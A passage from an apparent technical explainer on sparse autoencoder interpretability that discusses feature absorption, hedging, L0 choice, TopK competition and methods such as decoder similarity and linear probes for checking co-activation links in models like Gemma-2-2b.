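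On Gemma-2-2b, with five levels from 128 to 32,768 features, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several benchmarks. One benchmark preferred higher weights, and the team couldn't explain why. A single weight also can't balance every concept. None of the benchmarks measured co-activation, so nobody has shown that these SAEs give more accurate graphs.

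### When L0 is wrong

Even a wide enough SAE can mix correlated concepts together if too few features are active per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. One concept correlated positively with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed part of the first concept into the features for the other four, even though its training started from the correct solution. With negative correlations, the mixed-in components were negative too.

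Mixing gives the four features a shared component, so their decoder directions look alike even though their concepts are unrelated. Someone who used decoder similarity to confirm a group could mistake this for evidence that the features belong together.

An SAE with mixed features can have a lower reconstruction error than one with correct features, so the error doesn't reveal the problem. In a larger toy model with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, training an SAE with an L0 of 5 corrupted every feature. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with correct features limited to the same L0. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, but many others stayed correct.

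To find a suitable L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly decoder directions project onto typical activations. Clean features should have projections near zero on most inputs. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the projections rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of over 100 concept-detection tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

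An L0 of 200 is not a general rule, and the right value probably depends on the concept. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest Gemma-2-2b features with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although they warned against treating these values as optimal. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the setting was too high for some features and still too low for others.

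This also makes it harder to interpret Clarke and colleagues' finding that the "some of" and "all of" group has more distinct categories in a sparser SAE. The sparser SAE may separate the concepts better, or each of its features may already contain parts of the others, so that fewer need to fire.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

A TopK SAE fills the same number of places on every token. The variance of the total is therefore zero, and the variances and covariances of the individual features must cancel:

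$$\sum_i \text{Var}(B_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \text{Cov}(B_i, B_j) = 0$$

Here $B_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. If all $n$ features have the same firing rate, the average phi between pairs is $-1/(n-1)$. With five features and two places, this is −0.25, so a toy model can show strong negative correlations that come only from the fixed number of places. In the driving study's SAE, with 384 features and 24 places, it is −0.003, and with 32,768 features it is −0.00003.

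The average doesn't show where the losses occur. Features are dropped on tokens where many concepts are present, which are also the tokens with the most co-firing. Suppose two concepts are each present on 1% of tokens and together on 0.5%, which gives a phi of 0.49. If the budget removes the weaker feature on 40% of the shared tokens and nowhere else, phi falls to 0.33. A threshold of 0.35 would then discard the link, even though the true phi is above it.

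BatchTopK SAEs reduce the competition between features by fixing the total number of active features only across a batch, so a complex token can activate more features than a simple one. After training, researchers usually replace this rule with a single threshold for all features. The features then no longer compete when co-activations are counted, but they were still learned under competition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's JumpReLU SAEs did much better than their BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high, and they suspect this is partly because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature.

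### Tied encoders and decoders

Absorption depends on a mismatch between the parent's encoder, which contains a negative component of the child, and its decoder, which doesn't. A tied SAE uses the same weights for both, so the parent's feature can't exclude the child without also subtracting the child's direction from the reconstruction. In toy experiments, *Broken Latents* found that tied SAEs with more features than concepts recovered a parent and its two children perfectly. In such an SAE, the parent's feature fires on the children's inputs, so the measured phi matches the true one. In the test with eight features and four independent concepts, the tied SAE learned no combined feature and left the spare features unused.

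The advantage disappeared when concepts outnumbered features. With five features for 20 concepts, one parent had no feature of its own, and the features for two of its children each absorbed part of its direction. Both features then fired weakly when the parent was present without either child. With a cutoff of zero, such features fire together on nearly every input that contains the parent, so phi could approach 1 even if the children are independent. A hedged concept can therefore lose its own links and also create false ones between other features.

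The weak firings appeared as separate peaks in each feature's activation histogram. Penalizing weak activations during training restored the correct features in this toy model. The same penalty has not worked well on language models, perhaps because the peaks overlap there. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b still showed absorption-like problems, as the toy results predict if the model has more concepts than the SAE has features.

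### Splitting features into shared parts

A second SAE may be able to separate concepts that a wide SAE has merged into one feature. The second-level SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* split each of a GPT-2 Small SAE's 49,152 decoder directions into about four parts on average. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

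On the word "Einstein", the first SAE may fire only the Einstein feature, so co-activation counts show no link between "scientist" and "Germany". A researcher could instead count a part as active whenever a feature that contains it fires, and build the graph from the parts. Features that share a part also form natural groups, even if they never fire together. Ideally, the method should return "starts with S" as one of the parts of the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues call the method a promising direction for fixing absorption.

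The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The second SAE had just 49,152 training examples, far fewer than an ordinary SAE, and it can make the same errors as the first. Counting by parts also makes "scientist" and "Germany" co-fire every time the text mentions Einstein, so one frequent name could create a strong link between them.

### Checking a suspicious pair

Comparing SAEs of several widths and L0 values helps separate the two main errors, because absorption grows with width while hedging shrinks. If a parent and child co-fire in an SAE with 4,000 features but exclude each other in one with 65,000, and the concepts are the same in both, absorption is the likely cause. If the child has a feature only in the wider SAE, the narrower one was probably hedging. Each setting needs two or three seeds, since features also change between seeds.

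Decoder similarity helps find features that an SAE has missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, adding a feature from a wider GPT-2 Small SAE to a narrower one tended to improve the narrower SAE's reconstruction if the feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the narrower SAE's features was below 0.7. Such features likely represent something the narrower SAE had missed. The equivalent cutoff for the Gemma SAEs was 0.4, so the cutoff has to be set separately for each family of SAEs.

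Within one SAE, the most useful pairs to check are features that never fire together but have similar decoder directions. At full absorption in the toy model, the cosine between the parent and child directions is 0.71, but in a real SAE it can be far lower, as the 0.12 for "short" suggests. A high cosine cutoff would miss these low-cosine pairs, while a low cutoff would also return features for different values of one variable, such as days of the week, and features that have split.

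The encoder offers a further clue. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the two decoder directions have a dot product of $\delta$, but the parent's encoder gives no response to the child's decoder direction:

$$(u - \delta v)\cdot(v + \delta u) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

A pair with clearly similar decoders and no such response is a good candidate for absorption. This pattern doesn't prove absorption, since the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons.

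The most direct check is a linear probe. The researcher labels text for the parent concept, trains the probe on the model's activations, and uses the probe's firing record instead of the parent feature's. In the example with rates of 25% and 5%, an accurate probe would have a phi of 0.40 with the child's feature, compared with −0.11 for the parent's own feature. The researcher can then look at inputs where the probe fires but the parent's feature does not, see which features have taken over, and remove them to test whether the model relies on them.

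A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Removing features at a word stops being informative once the model has moved the word's information to later tokens, which happened after layer 17 in Chanin and colleagues' spelling task. A probe also needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already named, so it can check a suspected link but can't search the whole graph for missing links.
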